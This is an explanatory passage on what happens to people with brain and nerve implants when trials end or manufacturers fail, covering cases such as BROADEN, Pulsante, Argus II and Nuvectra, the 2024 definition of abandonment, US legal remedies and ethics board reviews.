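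Gilbert, Ienca and Cook based their argument on interviews with one participant over six years. She felt more in control of her life with the implant, and described a lasting, traumatic loss after its removal. They argued that the device had given her new abilities to act and that removing it deprived her of them. Ienca had earlier proposed a human right to psychological continuity, which would protect people from outside interference that disrupts their sense of who they are. He told MIT Technology Review that if a device has become part of someone's self, only medical necessity could justify removing it without their consent.

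This is one person's testimony, and much of it is retrospective. But Cook ran the trial, so he had little reason to exaggerate its harm.

There is also a serious safety case for removing such implants. An unsupported implant carries the usual risks of hardware left in the body, and in time it gets hard to find anyone who understands it. If a warning device's software stops keeping up with changes in the user's brain signals, the lights may show a low risk shortly before a seizure, and someone who trusts them may be in the bath or crossing a road. A person who relied on the device as much as Leggett did would be especially at risk.

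But these reasons justify switching a device off and recommending its removal, not insisting on surgery, which has its own risks, when the patient would rather keep an implant that no longer works. A rule against forced removal, which later guidance included, would have protected Leggett's choice to keep the hardware. It would not have given her the batteries, software updates and engineer that a warning device needs to be of any use. The human rights argument is weakest here, because a right to refuse an operation is easier to defend than a right to have an insolvent company keep a product running.

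### Averages and single lives

Neither trial found a clear clinical benefit for participants as a group in the first few months, but both had participants who desperately wanted to keep their implants. Neurocritic (2015), in *Website for the BROADEN™ study, which was terminated*, recorded BROADEN participants' accounts of their treatment, which ranged from side effects that were "at times, worse than the depression itself" to "a second chance at life".

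Trials compare groups because a person can improve for reasons other than the treatment. Twelve of the 60 people on stimulation responded, but since 17% of the sham group also responded, about ten of the 60 would probably have done so with the device off. Nobody, including the twelve themselves, could tell which of them owed their improvement to the stimulator.

The case of Lisa Wick, a teacher from Minnesota, illustrates the difficulty. She told Dobbs that her depression lifted on the operating table in 2008, and she was certain that someone had just turned the stimulator on. But under the trial's protocol, surgeons delivered no stimulation during the operation, so something else probably caused what she felt that day. She then stayed well for years, until an infection that followed a battery change in 2015 forced surgeons to remove the whole system. Her depression came back. Almost a year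 later a team in Dallas gave her a new implant, and she recovered again over the following year. She knew each time whether she had a device, so her relapse and recovery don't prove that the stimulation helped her, but any doctor treating her would have to take them seriously.

Averages can also mislead, because if stimulation helps some people and harms others, the effects may cancel out. A rating scale can be wrong about an individual patient. When Jim obtained his medical records, he found that the trial had counted him as a responder, although he said he had told his doctors all along that he was getting no benefit. Seizure counts can miss a benefit too, since a seizure warning might let someone go out alone without changing how many seizures they have.

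Approving a device and letting someone keep one are separate decisions. Approval has to rest largely on group results, because new patients must accept brain surgery before anyone knows whether they will benefit. In a 2022 editorial, Neurotech Reports objected to the notion that "if we can't help everybody we shouldn't help anybody". The objection is fair, but it applies less well to BROADEN, because the controlled part of the trial had not shown that stimulation helped anybody.

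Someone who already has the implant is in a different position, because she has been through the surgery, removal carries its own risks, and her history with the device is now evidence too. If she agreed beforehand, her doctors could strengthen that evidence by switching the stimulator off for a while without telling her when. They would have to watch her closely, and if she had a history of suicidal depression, the risk of relapse might be too high.

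### What a sponsor owes people afterwards

In 2009 Fins proposed a principle of non-abandonment. Hansson quotes his argument that once a participant has an implant, investigators and sponsors have "a clinical responsibility to provide on-going care" and must bear the costs. The participant has taken a risk for the benefit of future patients, and may depend on specialists available only through the study. Losing stimulation can itself do harm, according to the chapter that Fins co-wrote. A participant in a brain-injury trial wanted future volunteers to know that they might go back to their old selves if someone turned their device off.

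*Proceedings of the Sixth Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* notes that American sponsors had no legal duty to provide continued access. In Stanford Law School's *Brain Implant Trials Raise Ethical Concerns*, the law professor Hank Greely points out that sponsors rarely have to pay even participants' medical costs from taking part, which he thinks is wrong.

Hansson agrees with Fins. He thinks a trial must pay for removal, and also that participants who want to keep an implant for its medical benefits should be able to do so free of charge. One of his examples is the Dobelle project, which ended in 2005. Blind people paid up to $200,000 for electrodes on the visual cortex, and some learned to find objects with them. They felt a profound loss when the devices failed or the study stopped.

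If an implant takes over a significant part of an organ's function, he calls it a "supplemented body part" and thinks the person has much the same right to it as to a kidney. The right lasts only while the implant works, but even after it stops working, nobody may remove it without consent. This theory fits an artificial heart better than Leggett's device, since no organ predicts seizures. Hansson also gives weight to whether people feel that an implant is part of them, but he doesn't think the feeling is enough, because a smartphone could then qualify.

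The problem of averages also affects Hansson's appeal to international rules. The Declaration of Helsinki, as he quotes it, requires provisions for participants who still need an intervention "identified as beneficial in the trial". BROADEN identified no such benefit, so a sponsor could comply and provide nothing. Hansson's conclusion follows only if a benefit to the individual participant is enough.

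The usual objection to a duty of support is that a sponsor cannot promise lifelong care for a device it has not shown to work. Fins's chapter considers the objections that nobody may know whether the benefit is real, that participants may already have gained something from taking part, and that extra costs could mean fewer trials. American judges raised the concern about fewer trials when they ruled that a drug company need not keep supplying an experimental treatment for Parkinson's disease. They also worried about making a company supply something it believed to be dangerous. That is a good reason to limit any duty of support, but it doesn't apply to BROADEN, because St. Jude itself said it did not stop for safety reasons.

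The chapter argues that upkeep would probably cost a small fraction of what a company spends on research and development. For BROADEN, if 44 people each needed three new generators over 20 years, at $14,000 per replacement, the bill would be about $1.8 million before any programming visits or repairs. That would have added nearly a fifth to the cost of the trial, which Dobbs puts at roughly $10 million. The increase would have been significant, but St. Jude was making an operating profit of more than $1 billion a year and could have afforded it.

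A sponsor could also promise something between lifelong care and none, such as support for a fixed number of years, or batteries and check-ups but no upgrades, and tell people which before they have surgery. A promise would have done little for Leggett, however, because NeuroVista had no money left to keep it. Fins and his co-author want sponsors to set funds aside at the start of a trial, and the FDA to make sure participants get the support they were owed.

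## 2019 to 2024: companies that stopped supporting implanted devices

NeuroVista's failure affected 15 trial volunteers. From 2019 onwards, companies with hundreds or thousands of users also failed. Many of those users had received their implants as approved products offered by their doctors, not as part of an experiment.

### Autonomic Technologies

Cluster headache causes attacks of severe pain around the eye, and drugs don't help everyone. The American company Autonomic Technologies developed a stimulator called Pulsante for people who had run out of other options. Surgeons insert it through a cut inside the mouth, near the molars, and fix it to the upper jaw so that its electrodes reach a group of nerve cells deep in the face. The patient operates it with a remote controller, according to the treatment review *15. Cluster Headache*. The implant gets its power from outside the body, so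 patients don't need surgery to replace batteries, but a broken controller can disable an implant that still works.

Pulsante had better evidence behind it than the BROADEN stimulator. *Neurostimulation Treatment in Chronic Cluster Headache* (Evers and Summ, 2021) describes a trial that compared 36 patients on real stimulation with 40 on sham stimulation. Pain had eased after 15 minutes in 62% of cases with real stimulation. Evers and Summ found only one other type of stimulation for chronic cluster headache that was supported by a positive sham-controlled trial. The company had already closed when *The Lancet Neurology* published the results.

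The company ran out of money in late 2019, according to Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land* (2025). Neurotech Reports blamed "regulatory fraud", an allegation that Russo does not repeat. More than 700 people had the implant. *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* (Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these users and their doctors lost access to the company's software, which they needed to recalibrate the stimulator and keep it effective.

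Markus Möllmann-Bohle, one of the 700, is an electrical engineer and has kept his device working with great effort, which few patients could do. Russo reports that most users' devices stopped working long ago and that those users are in severe pain again.

The 700 included both trial participants and ordinary patients. The American trial had only 93 patients. The device had a CE mark, which allows a manufacturer to sell a product in Europe, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Data Collection on the ATI Neurostimulation System* describes a registry for people treated under it. *Sphenopalatine ganglion stimulation for cluster headache* followed 97 European patients. A year later, 85 still had the implant, and about two-thirds of those 85 had responded to it.

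Accounts of what happened next conflict. Saver and Saver treat all 700 as trial participants, and write that these participants regained access to the software after another company bought the rights and the FDA granted the device "breakthrough" status. That status speeds up the agency's review of a device but doesn't permit its sale. The buyer, Unity HA, renamed itself Realeve in 2021 as it prepared to bring Pulsante back to market. Realeve (2023) still aimed to get US approval and a European CE mark in 2024. In January 2024, Lansbergen, de Vos and colleagues wrote in *Occipital nerve stimulation in medically intractable chronic cluster headache* that as far as they knew the treatment was no longer available, and no country had formally approved it for cluster headache.

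Some users may have regained access to the software for a time, but later sources make it hard to believe that access was restored for users generally. The new owner seems to have been relaunching a product rather than supporting existing users. Its 2023 announcement cited "more than 700 patients", presumably those same users, as proof that the technology worked.

### Second Sight and Nuvectra

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by an inherited disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sends pictures to a processor that the user wears, which turns them into signals for electrodes on the retina, and the user sees patterns of light. The implant went on sale in Europe in 2011 and the FDA approved it in 2013, so most users were ordinary patients, though the earliest were trial participants.

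In 2020 Second Sight laid off most of its workforce. Kouvas and colleagues reported that about 350 people were using its technology at the time. Their implants kept working at first, but glasses and processors wear out, and users had lost the company that repaired and adjusted them. Second Sight merged with a developer of drug implants in 2022. Five years after the layoffs, Kouvas and colleagues still described the technology as obsolete and unsupported, and did not mention anyone resuming support.

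Nuvectra's users were also mostly ordinary patients. More than 3,000 people had its spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and another American company, Cirtec Medical, bought its patents and designs. In 2021 Cirtec announced that it had stopped marketing the stimulator and would open the confidential technical information to any company seeking approval for a similar device. That might help a future manufacturer, but it does little for someone who already has a Nuvectra stimulator and needs a new generator to fit the old leads.

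Nuvectra's users can switch to another company's spinal stimulator, an option Argus II users did not have. Switching requires another operation, and Saver and Saver cite an estimate of $40,000 for replacing an obsolete stimulator.

A third American maker of spinal stimulators, Stimwave, filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, leaving thousands of users and their doctors uncertain. Its problems had begun well before then. MassDevice reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Stimwave's former chief executive of misleading investors about a device that included a fake component. Surgeons had implanted the component in patients, and it did nothing. A court has since convicted and sentenced the former chief executive, according to Kouvas and colleagues.

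### What a buyer takes on

Someone who buys a failed company's patents and designs doesn't normally take on its obligations to users, so how much a rescue helps those users depends on what the buyer wants.

A rescue did help people with the PRIMA retinal implant, a tiny light-powered chip that sits under the retina and receives images from special glasses. The French company Pixium Vision developed it for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. Pixium became insolvent while researchers were still following 38 trial participants who had the implant. In 2024 Science Corporation, an American company that also works on brain-computer interfaces, bought the technology and continued the trial.

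Science Corporation needed the participants' results to sell PRIMA, and it could get them only by keeping the implants running. Cirtec had no comparable reason to look after Nuvectra's old customers. This suggests that people may be safer when a company fails in the middle of a promising trial than when it fails with a product already on sale. The inference rests on very few cases, and at least one counts against it. The German company Retina Implant closed in 2019, when 38 people had its device, even though 14 of 15 participants in its trial could perceive light better with it.

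### How support runs out

Some companies set an end date for support. EndoStim, whose stimulator treated digestive disorders, announced that clinical and technical help would stop after 14 January 2020. More often, support ends gradually, and users find out what is no longer available when something breaks.

A company that stops supporting its implants has usually run out of money first. Implant companies spend their investors' funds for years before they sell anything, and a disappointing trial can drive those investors away. Saver and Saver point out that a company may also drop a device that did well in early tests if the market looks too small or the likely price too low. Solvent companies also abandon devices when they replace them with newer models that don't work with the old parts.

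Spare parts run out next. When a factory stops making chargers, controllers and generators, clinics can use their remaining stock, but after that one broken charger may end someone's treatment. Users can't easily buy substitutes because manufacturers design these parts to work only with their own implants.

Software is harder still, because the obstacle is legal as well as technical. Patents, copyrights and licences can prevent users and their doctors from changing the settings or repairing faults without permission from the manufacturer or a company that supplied a component. A failing company has a reason to refuse, because its intellectual property may be its most valuable remaining asset, and buyers and creditors will want it free of other people's claims. Updates also stop, and Kouvas and colleagues warn that hackers could exploit unpatched flaws, though the documented weaknesses they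 cite are in pacemakers, not brain implants.

Participants also depend on people who know how to look after the device. Most hospitals with a cardiology department can help someone with a pacemaker, but for a new type of neural implant, even adjusting the settings or changing a battery may take specially trained staff. There may be only a few such people in the country, and they change jobs. If a trial's lead investigator moves to another hospital, the money for follow-up may go too, leaving the participants behind.

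Someone also has to pay for whatever care is still possible. Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, covers some routine costs of a clinical trial, but not the experimental device itself. Even after an implant is approved, insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining or repairing it until they see more evidence that it works.

Losing any one of these can be enough to leave a patient without a working implant. A patient with good insurance still cannot replace a charger that nobody makes, and a working charger does not help if the patient's doctor cannot open the software. Möllmann-Bohle has kept his implant working because he could do an engineer's work himself.

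### The 2024 definition of abandonment

By 2023 people were calling many of these situations "abandonment", but the word had no agreed meaning. After a two-day meeting on neural interfaces that September at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, a group of 11 people set out to define it. They searched a large medical database, but only seven of the 734 articles they found dealt with the subject, so they based the definition mostly on their own experience and discussion. The group included three ethicists, several clinicians and engineers, a specialist in device regulation and two people with implants. Some members also had ties to device companies, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

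Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (2024), proposed that any one of four failures should count as abandonment:

1. The consent process did not tell people what plans there were for medical, technical and financial support during and after the trial, or that there were no plans.
2. Those responsible did not provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
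3. Nobody dealt with an immediate need, such as an infection or a device that needed reprogramming, which could make the implant unsafe or less effective.
4. A trial failed, its consent process had not covered continued access to the device or to later ones that might work as well, and its organisers made no reasonable effort to arrange access and support for people who were benefiting.

Okun and colleagues say that a failed trial isn't abandonment if the organisers warned participants that it might stop, tell them when it does, and help them find other accepted treatments. They add that stopping may be the responsible thing to do if a device is dangerous or useless.

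The cluster-headache users fit the second and third descriptions, assuming their implants were still within the labelled lifetime. The fourth description doesn't fit BROADEN well, because its consent form disclosed the limits on free care and the company did more than the form promised.

BROADEN also suggests a weakness in the definition, which lets a sponsor avoid too much through disclosure alone. A sponsor that tells every participant it has no plans to support them has avoided the first failure, and probably the fourth, which requires both poor disclosure and a lack of effort. Only the second and third failures depend entirely on what people do for the user, and the second depends on what counts as "reasonable".

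It is also unclear how long the duty in the second failure lasts. An approved stimulator may have a labelled lifetime, but an experimental one may not. A diagram in the same article describes the duty as support "during and after a clinical trial" and omits the labelled lifetime. On that reading, the duty might not cover an ordinary patient with a Nuvectra stimulator, but it might entitle a trial participant to support indefinitely.

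The definition also doesn't specify who must act once the manufacturer no longer exists. Okun and colleagues want insurers to share the responsibility, but don't say who should pay for removing an unsupported device. They also discuss "shelving", in which a device works in a trial but never reaches patients, for example because a company buys the rights to block it. They consider this legal but ethically troubling, and don't list it as a form of abandonment. Their literature search covered stimulators of the brain, vagus nerve and spinal cord, so it wasn't designed to find problems specific to retinal implants or brain-computer interfaces.

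### Why American law offers little redress

The definition has no legal force. Someone in the US who wants a court to order help or compensation has to use older kinds of legal claim, and Saver and Saver conclude that few would succeed.

A patient can sue a doctor who failed to disclose an important risk. But if the consent form warned that support might end, the doctor has met the duty to disclose that risk, even if support later ends. The law lets competent adults accept serious risks for a chance of improvement, including the risk of being left with an implant that nobody will maintain.

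In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient usually has to prove that the care fell below what the profession customarily provides. Sponsors have customarily provided little after a trial ends, so a team that provides little may be meeting the standard. Judges also tend to want proof of physical injury, but people who lose an implant often describe other harms, such as losing their independence or their sense of who they are. And if the trial found no overall benefit, the company can argue that taking the device away did no harm.

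The law recognises abandonment by a doctor, but only in a narrow sense. A doctor who wants to stop treating a patient must give notice and allow time to find another doctor, but usually doesn't have to give a reason. In some states the patient has a claim only if the doctor left at a critical stage of treatment. Whether the rule applies to researchers is uncertain. Patients with an approved device have a stronger position than research participants because they clearly have a doctor. The rule may not help them much, though, since often the doctor is still willing to help and the manufacturer has gone.

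Doctors may also owe patients a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty like that of a trustee. Clear disclosure at the start can do much to satisfy that duty too. It is doubtful that researchers owe the same duty, because their first aim is to produce knowledge, not to do what is best for each participant.

Contract law looks more useful when a company has promised support, though many judges don't regard a consent form as a contract. The participant can leave at any time and promises almost nothing in return, and the form's purpose is to show that someone explained the risks. The promise may also be the research team's rather than the sponsor's. The participant signs the form after talking to the research team, and the sponsor, which controls the device, usually doesn't sign it.

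Regulators and ethics boards do little to fill these gaps. No statute or regulation clearly requires the FDA to consider, when it approves an implant, whether anyone will be able to support it in ten years. Its guidance for researchers calls for treatment of medical problems that arise from a study, even after the study ends, but Saver and Saver read this as covering only urgent and unexpected problems, which would exclude a flat battery. Once a trial is over, an ethics board's main threat is to reject future studies by the same researchers and company, which doesn't work on a bankrupt company that will run no more studies.

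### The Amgen cases

The clearest test of the contract argument came from a drug trial. In the early 2000s, Amgen was testing a treatment for Parkinson's disease at several hospitals. The drug reached the brain through implanted pumps and catheters, but the dispute was over the drug itself. After disappointing early results, Amgen stopped all its trials of the drug in 2004, also citing possible dangers. Some participants were convinced that the drug was helping them. The FDA told Amgen that it could keep supplying certain people on compassionate grounds, but Amgen declined in February 2005.

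Several participants, who had agreed to brain surgery, sued. They cited wording in the consent form that let them choose to continue the drug for another 24 months after the study. They also said that one of the researchers had assured them Amgen would keep supplying it if it was at all effective.

The participants lost both *Suthers v. Amgen* (2005), in a federal trial court in New York, and *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), in a federal appeals court. The judges reasoned that the consent form was an agreement between the participants and the researchers. Amgen had signed a separate agreement with the researchers and their universities on how to run the trial, and the participants were not part of it. So Amgen had no contract with the participants that it could have broken.

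The participants also argued promissory estoppel, which can help someone who has relied on a promise even without a contract. The judges rejected this argument for a similar reason. In their view, Amgen had promised the participants nothing because it had never communicated with them directly.

The participants also argued that Amgen owed them a fiduciary duty to keep providing a drug that was helping them. The judges thought the company was too remote from the participants to owe such a duty. They added that the duty would conflict with the sponsor's obligations to the study as a whole, which require it to keep its distance from individual participants. The judge in *Suthers* doubted that even the researchers owed such a duty.

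Saver and Saver think the same reasoning would probably apply to an implant trial. A researcher might tell a participant that the company will look after her stimulator. The researcher cannot make the company do this, and the company itself has told her nothing. The sponsor may have promised in its agreement with the hospital to pay for participants' care after the trial, but she is not a party to that agreement. She could argue that the promise was intended for her benefit, but such claims are hard to win, and she would probably need the hospital's help to bring one.

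The federal appeals court for the western US ruled differently in *Dahl v. HEM Pharmaceuticals* (1993), treating a drug company's promise of a year's free treatment after a trial as binding. That promise was specific and had a time limit, so a participant's best protection in court may be a written commitment from the sponsor that states what it will provide and for how long, rather than a researcher's general assurance.

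A judge can order a solvent sponsor to supply a drug or replace a battery, but a bankrupt one has no staff to do the work. If the cluster-headache patients had won damages from Autonomic Technologies, they would have had to share its remaining assets with other creditors, and they would still have needed someone to unlock the software.

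## 2020 to 2025: what participants understood and what ethics boards asked

A clear warning in the consent form gives a sponsor a good defence in an American court and meets some of what the 2024 definition of abandonment requires. But it helps participants only if they understand it and somebody has checked the plan behind it. Between 2020 and 2025, several research groups studied this by interviewing participants, surveying investigators and asking ethics boards what they had discussed.

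### What participants remembered

*Post-trial access in implanted neural device research* (Lázaro-Muñoz, Pham and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people in American trials of adaptive DBS, in which the stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its pulses in response. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five obsessive-compulsive disorder, four Tourette syndrome, and four tremor or dystonia. The consent process in their trials had covered what would happen to the device after the trial ended.

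A few days to a few weeks after that process, and before surgery, the interviewers asked whether participants remembered discussing how the device would be maintained after the study ended. Eight did, eight did not, and five gave unclear answers. Six months after surgery, 12 remembered such a discussion, seven did not, and two gave unclear answers.

The later figures are better, but by then everyone had the implant, and the first interview may have prompted some people to ask. Someone could also recall the conversation without understanding it, and still be wrong about who pays for the next battery. With only 21 people, the exact proportions don't mean much, and the researchers don't claim they apply to other trials. Still, at least a third of these participants could not recall the subject at either interview, even though their trials had covered it.

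Sankary, Zelinsky and colleagues interviewed 16 people for *Exit from Brain Device Research* (2022). All had left trials of DBS or responsive neurostimulation, in which an implant detects the start of a seizure and sends pulses to stop it. Many were poorly prepared for the end of the study. Saver and Saver, who summarise the interviews, write that a fair number misunderstood how their care would pass from the study to ordinary medicine. Some were also unsure whether they could keep using the device.

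The former participants mostly described the decision to keep or remove the implant as straightforward. But seven of the nine who had the device removed when the trial ended had little to decide, because the protocol required removal.

Sankary and colleagues suspected that participants missed the information because they were concentrating on their symptoms and the hope of relief. Some of the 23 researchers whom Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues interviewed thought much the same. One said that someone awaiting brain surgery has "a zillion things" to get through before the end of the study. Another said that people don't really care at the time, then get upset when the battery dies and they face a $20,000 bill.

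Desperation probably adds to this. Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues use the term "treatment search fatigue" for what happens to people who have tried everything and may focus more on possible benefits than on risks. An Australian study of six people in a DBS trial for depression and five of their caregivers is titled *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*. People who see the choice that way are unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of paying for a new generator in year six.

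*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which symptoms returned after stimulation stopped and were sometimes worse than before the implant. A participant who has forgotten the conversation about batteries may not know to plan for the return of symptoms.

Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues suggest including the arrangements for the device in the short summary of key information that now opens American consent forms. This would be easy and might help, but they didn't test it, and people who forget a conversation may also forget a summary.

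### Who participants thought should pay

Most participants in these studies thought people should be able to keep a device that helps them. Sixteen of the 21 adaptive DBS participants said so before surgery, and 17 did six months afterward. Nobody disagreed at either interview, although a few were unclear or didn't get the question. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports a separate set of interviews in which 15 of 16 people took the same view.

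Participants' opinions about who should pay for the device's upkeep changed after surgery. Before surgery, 14 of the 21 thought that health insurers should pay some or all of it, and five named the manufacturer. Six months after surgery, eight named insurers and ten named the manufacturer. Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that participants had by then seen how much data the company was getting from them. One participant thought the company and the hospital should both "tip me" by letting him or her keep the device. Another felt that participants should pay, because they had agreed to, but was nervous about whether the insurer would help.

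Some developers are less sure that anyone has wronged these participants. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, a developer of a visual implant called the lack of continued access in first-in-human studies a grey area, because participants hear many times that they may not benefit personally and still consent. However, someone can accept that they may not benefit without having considered that they might benefit and then lose that benefit. Another developer in the study had watched a tetraplegic participant give up a BCI-controlled exoskeleton after long training, and described the person's shock and loss.

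Thirteen of the 23 researchers were worried about how trials handled continued access. Four described keeping costs down for former participants by billing specialised device visits as ordinary appointments. Continued access is particularly difficult for people with Tourette syndrome. A researcher quoted in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* explained that the condition needs strong stimulation, which drains batteries quickly, and that insurers won't pay for replacements because the FDA has not approved the treatment.

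### What trial teams published and what they planned

Someone deciding whether to join a DBS trial would find little published about how earlier trials ended. *Publication of Study Exit Procedures in Clinical Trials of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sankary, Nallapan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 71 articles from 47 trials, published between 2007 and 2019. Nine trials had published a description of how participants would leave, and only three of those had also published the procedure for removing the device.

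Twenty-five trials lost at least one participant. Researchers reported the number who left for 24 of these trials, but gave reasons for only 19.

Some of what they did publish was optimistic. One protocol described removal as "a simple operation with minimal risks", but Jim spent four hours in surgery after BROADEN. In another trial, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asked surgeons to take out his stimulator because it had become part of his obsessions. They removed it without complications after 21 months. The team then lost touch with him, so the published record doesn't cover what happened to him afterwards, which is what a future participant would most want to know.

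A trial may have a plan that was never published, because journals don't always print protocols and the American rule that requires researchers to post them doesn't cover early feasibility studies of devices. Higgins, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Post-trial access to implantable neural devices*, therefore asked the investigators. They identified 309 recent trials around the world and received usable answers from 66 investigators about 65 of them. Just over half of those 65 were trials of deep brain stimulation, and six involved brain-computer interfaces in the cortex.

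The investigators' answers suggest much more planning for post-trial access than the published record does. Of the investigators, 88% said they had included plans for it in the protocol they sent to their ethics board, and 77% said they had included them in the consent agreement. Only 53% said the board had required a plan, so many investigators must have included one without being required to.

The gap between 88% and 77% could mean that some boards saw a plan that participants did not, but it may also have a harmless explanation. The difference almost disappeared among DBS trials, and two investigators testing spinal cord stimulators had marked the consent question "not applicable", possibly because their participants already had stimulators as part of ordinary care.

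Higgins and colleagues also asked what happened to the implants. Of the 33 investigators who had worked on trials that had ended, about two-thirds said every participant still had the device afterwards, and the rest said most did. None reported that a device had been removed because its manufacturer had lost interest, as happened to Rita Leggett.

The survey suggests that Foulkes and colleagues overstate the problem, at least for the first few years, when they say participants "almost always lose access to device maintenance and care" once a trial ends. An implant can stay in someone's head without anyone maintaining it, but 73% of the surveyed investigators said the research team had contributed to continued access, mostly through follow-up care, and 27% said the sponsor had.

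The survey also has limitations. Investigators were reporting on their own conduct, and those who had left participants stranded may not have replied. Because the trials were recent, many participants would not yet have needed a second or third battery. Higgins and colleagues warn against reading the figures as estimates for the whole field.

Ninety-five per cent of the investigators thought there was an ethical obligation to provide continued access to participants who had benefited individually. BROADEN's participants would have wanted access to depend on individual benefit, since their trial showed no benefit for the group. Some investigators also worried about device removal. A neurologist running a trial of a cortical BCI said the biggest concern was who would pay if a participant chose to have the device out years after the trial. Ellen had the same problem with her stimulator.

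### What three Dutch ethics boards discussed

Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked ethics boards what they thought of the plans sent to them, which investigators can't report. The Netherlands has 14 of these boards, each with doctors, lawyers, ethicists, research methodologists and someone who represents participants. A board normally sends the researchers one round of written questions, and they revise the protocol in reply. If the board then rejects the protocol, the study cannot go ahead.

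In September 2023 Bassil and Jongsma searched the national register and found 78 protocols that involved implanting a neural device. Thirty-one were for spinal cord stimulators and only two were for BCIs. They wrote to the secretaries of 11 boards to ask about the protocols each had reviewed. Eight boards declined, mainly because they lacked the resources or thought the law prevented them from answering. The secretaries of the other three answered questions about 29 protocols, using the submitted documents, the boards' hearings and the boards' questions to the researchers who had submitted the protocols.

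| Subject | Protocols where the board discussed it | Not discussed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explantation | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Post-trial access | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| Post-trial care and support | 13 | 15 | 1 |
| Psychological harm | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The boards reviewed most of these trials without discussing how the implant might be removed, though this was not always neglect. Dutch researchers have to answer a question about post-trial access on the registration form, and when they had clearly written that participants could keep the device if they wished, the boards asked nothing further. The boards also regarded DBS and spinal cord stimulation as standard care, and expected ordinary doctors to take over when the study ended. That is sensible for an approved device in a country where insurers pay for it. For both BCI trials, where no such care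 existed, the boards discussed what would happen afterwards.

The boards' limited attention to psychological harm is harder to excuse. When they raised it, they mainly asked about implantation, including the stress of being awake during brain surgery and the risk of cognitive problems in people with Parkinson's disease and mild dementia. They hardly discussed the distress of losing a device, although Leggett's story had been public for years by the time of the study. In one meeting, it was the participants' representative who asked the researchers to find out whether DBS could cause any psychological harm at all.

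That is a small point in favour of having such a person on the board. *Participant Engagement, Epistemic Injustice, and Early‐Phase Implanted Neural Device Research* criticises the field for relying on interviews with participants, because the published studies don't explain how anyone will use the answers to design the next trial. A board member can at least demand a reply before the trial starts.

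### What the boards changed, and what they let through

In one case, the researchers planned to remove the implant after a year. The board objected that this conflicted with the Declaration of Helsinki, because participants who were benefiting should be able to continue. This is close to the reading of the Declaration that Hansson's argument depended on. The board was concerned with the people who would benefit, and it objected before anyone knew whether the trial would succeed. Bassil and Jongsma don't record how the researchers responded.

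A fixed removal date can be appropriate. Another study recruited paraplegic volunteers to investigate how the body functions, with no prospect of treating them. The team planned to remove the electrodes after five days. Removal would not deprive anyone of a therapy. Leaving the electrodes in would have exposed the volunteers to risk for no reason, so a rule that participants may always keep their implants would have made this study worse.

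Before one of the BCI trials began, participants heard about four options for what could eventually happen to the implant. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, including Bassil, later set out the same four options for researchers generally. The participant, the family and the neurosurgeon would decide together, preferably with psychological support.

Participants in one spinal cord stimulation trial learned their options only after the trial had finished. They could then use the information to choose between those options, but not to decide whether to have the operation. The trial went ahead even though the country's ethics review form included a question about post-trial access.

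Boards also caught mistakes and bad terms. One noticed that patients had been given two figures for the life of a battery, three to six years and up to 12. The shorter life could mean twice as many operations. In another case, the protocol allowed the manufacturer to end its agreement on the costs of the system and battery if it judged continuing "inappropriate, impractical or inadvisable". This resembles the clause in BROADEN's consent form that let St. Jude end free care by ending the study. The Dutch board told the team to use the conditions in a national model contract, which doesn't allow this.

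The ethics board for one brain-computer interface (BCI) study asked that the participant have continued access at no cost. It also asked whether the materials could safely stay in the body long term and who would pay for any damage.

### How far the Dutch evidence reaches

Answers from three boards that chose to respond don't show how often Dutch boards discuss removal, let alone boards in other countries. Bassil and Jongsma consider their 29 protocols representative of the 78 in the kinds of device, illness and organisation involved. That helps account for differences between trials, but the boards may differ more than the trials do.

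The replies could make ethics boards look better or worse than they are overall. A board with enough staff to search its files may also have enough staff to ask good questions, so the boards that replied may have had better habits than those that didn't. But a careful board could equally have refused because of its legal worries. The answers also depend on what secretaries could find. If members discussed removal but nobody wrote it down, it would probably appear in the table as "not discussed".

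The study shows that boards can approve an implant trial without discussing removal, and that they can get specific terms changed when they try. It can support both conclusions without a representative sample.

If an ethics board doesn't ask how participants will get care after a trial, the consequences will depend on the country. A Dutch participant with a standard stimulator can usually rely on ordinary care. An American whose insurer calls the treatment experimental may not have that option, so an American board has more reason to ask.

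Bassil and Jongsma describe boards' assessments of these trials as unexplored before their study, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. The best of that evidence is a survey by Higgins and colleagues, which found that about half of investigators had to give their board a plan. Forty per cent of the trials in the survey ran in the United States, though ten were Dutch, so it is not a fully independent check. It also shows only that boards asked for a plan, which can be a single sentence.

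Saver and Saver quote a consent form that the ethics board at Emory University, in Atlanta, approved for a trial of DBS for depression. The form made the cost of battery replacement surgery "the responsibility of you or your third party payer", meaning the insurer. The board had evidently seen the question of who pays for upkeep and accepted this answer, though one form can't show what American boards usually do.

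*Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* says one way participants can lose their devices is that ethics boards don't require a plan for post-trial care, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. *What Happens After a Neural Implant Study*, which Dasgupta, Klein and colleagues wrote after a workshop on the subject, reports wide variation in what happens to participants and little agreement on how to end a trial ethically. Almost all of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. *Consent in flux*, which deals with BCI research in China, cautions against assuming that North American and European studies represent other systems.

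### Why a board's leverage falls

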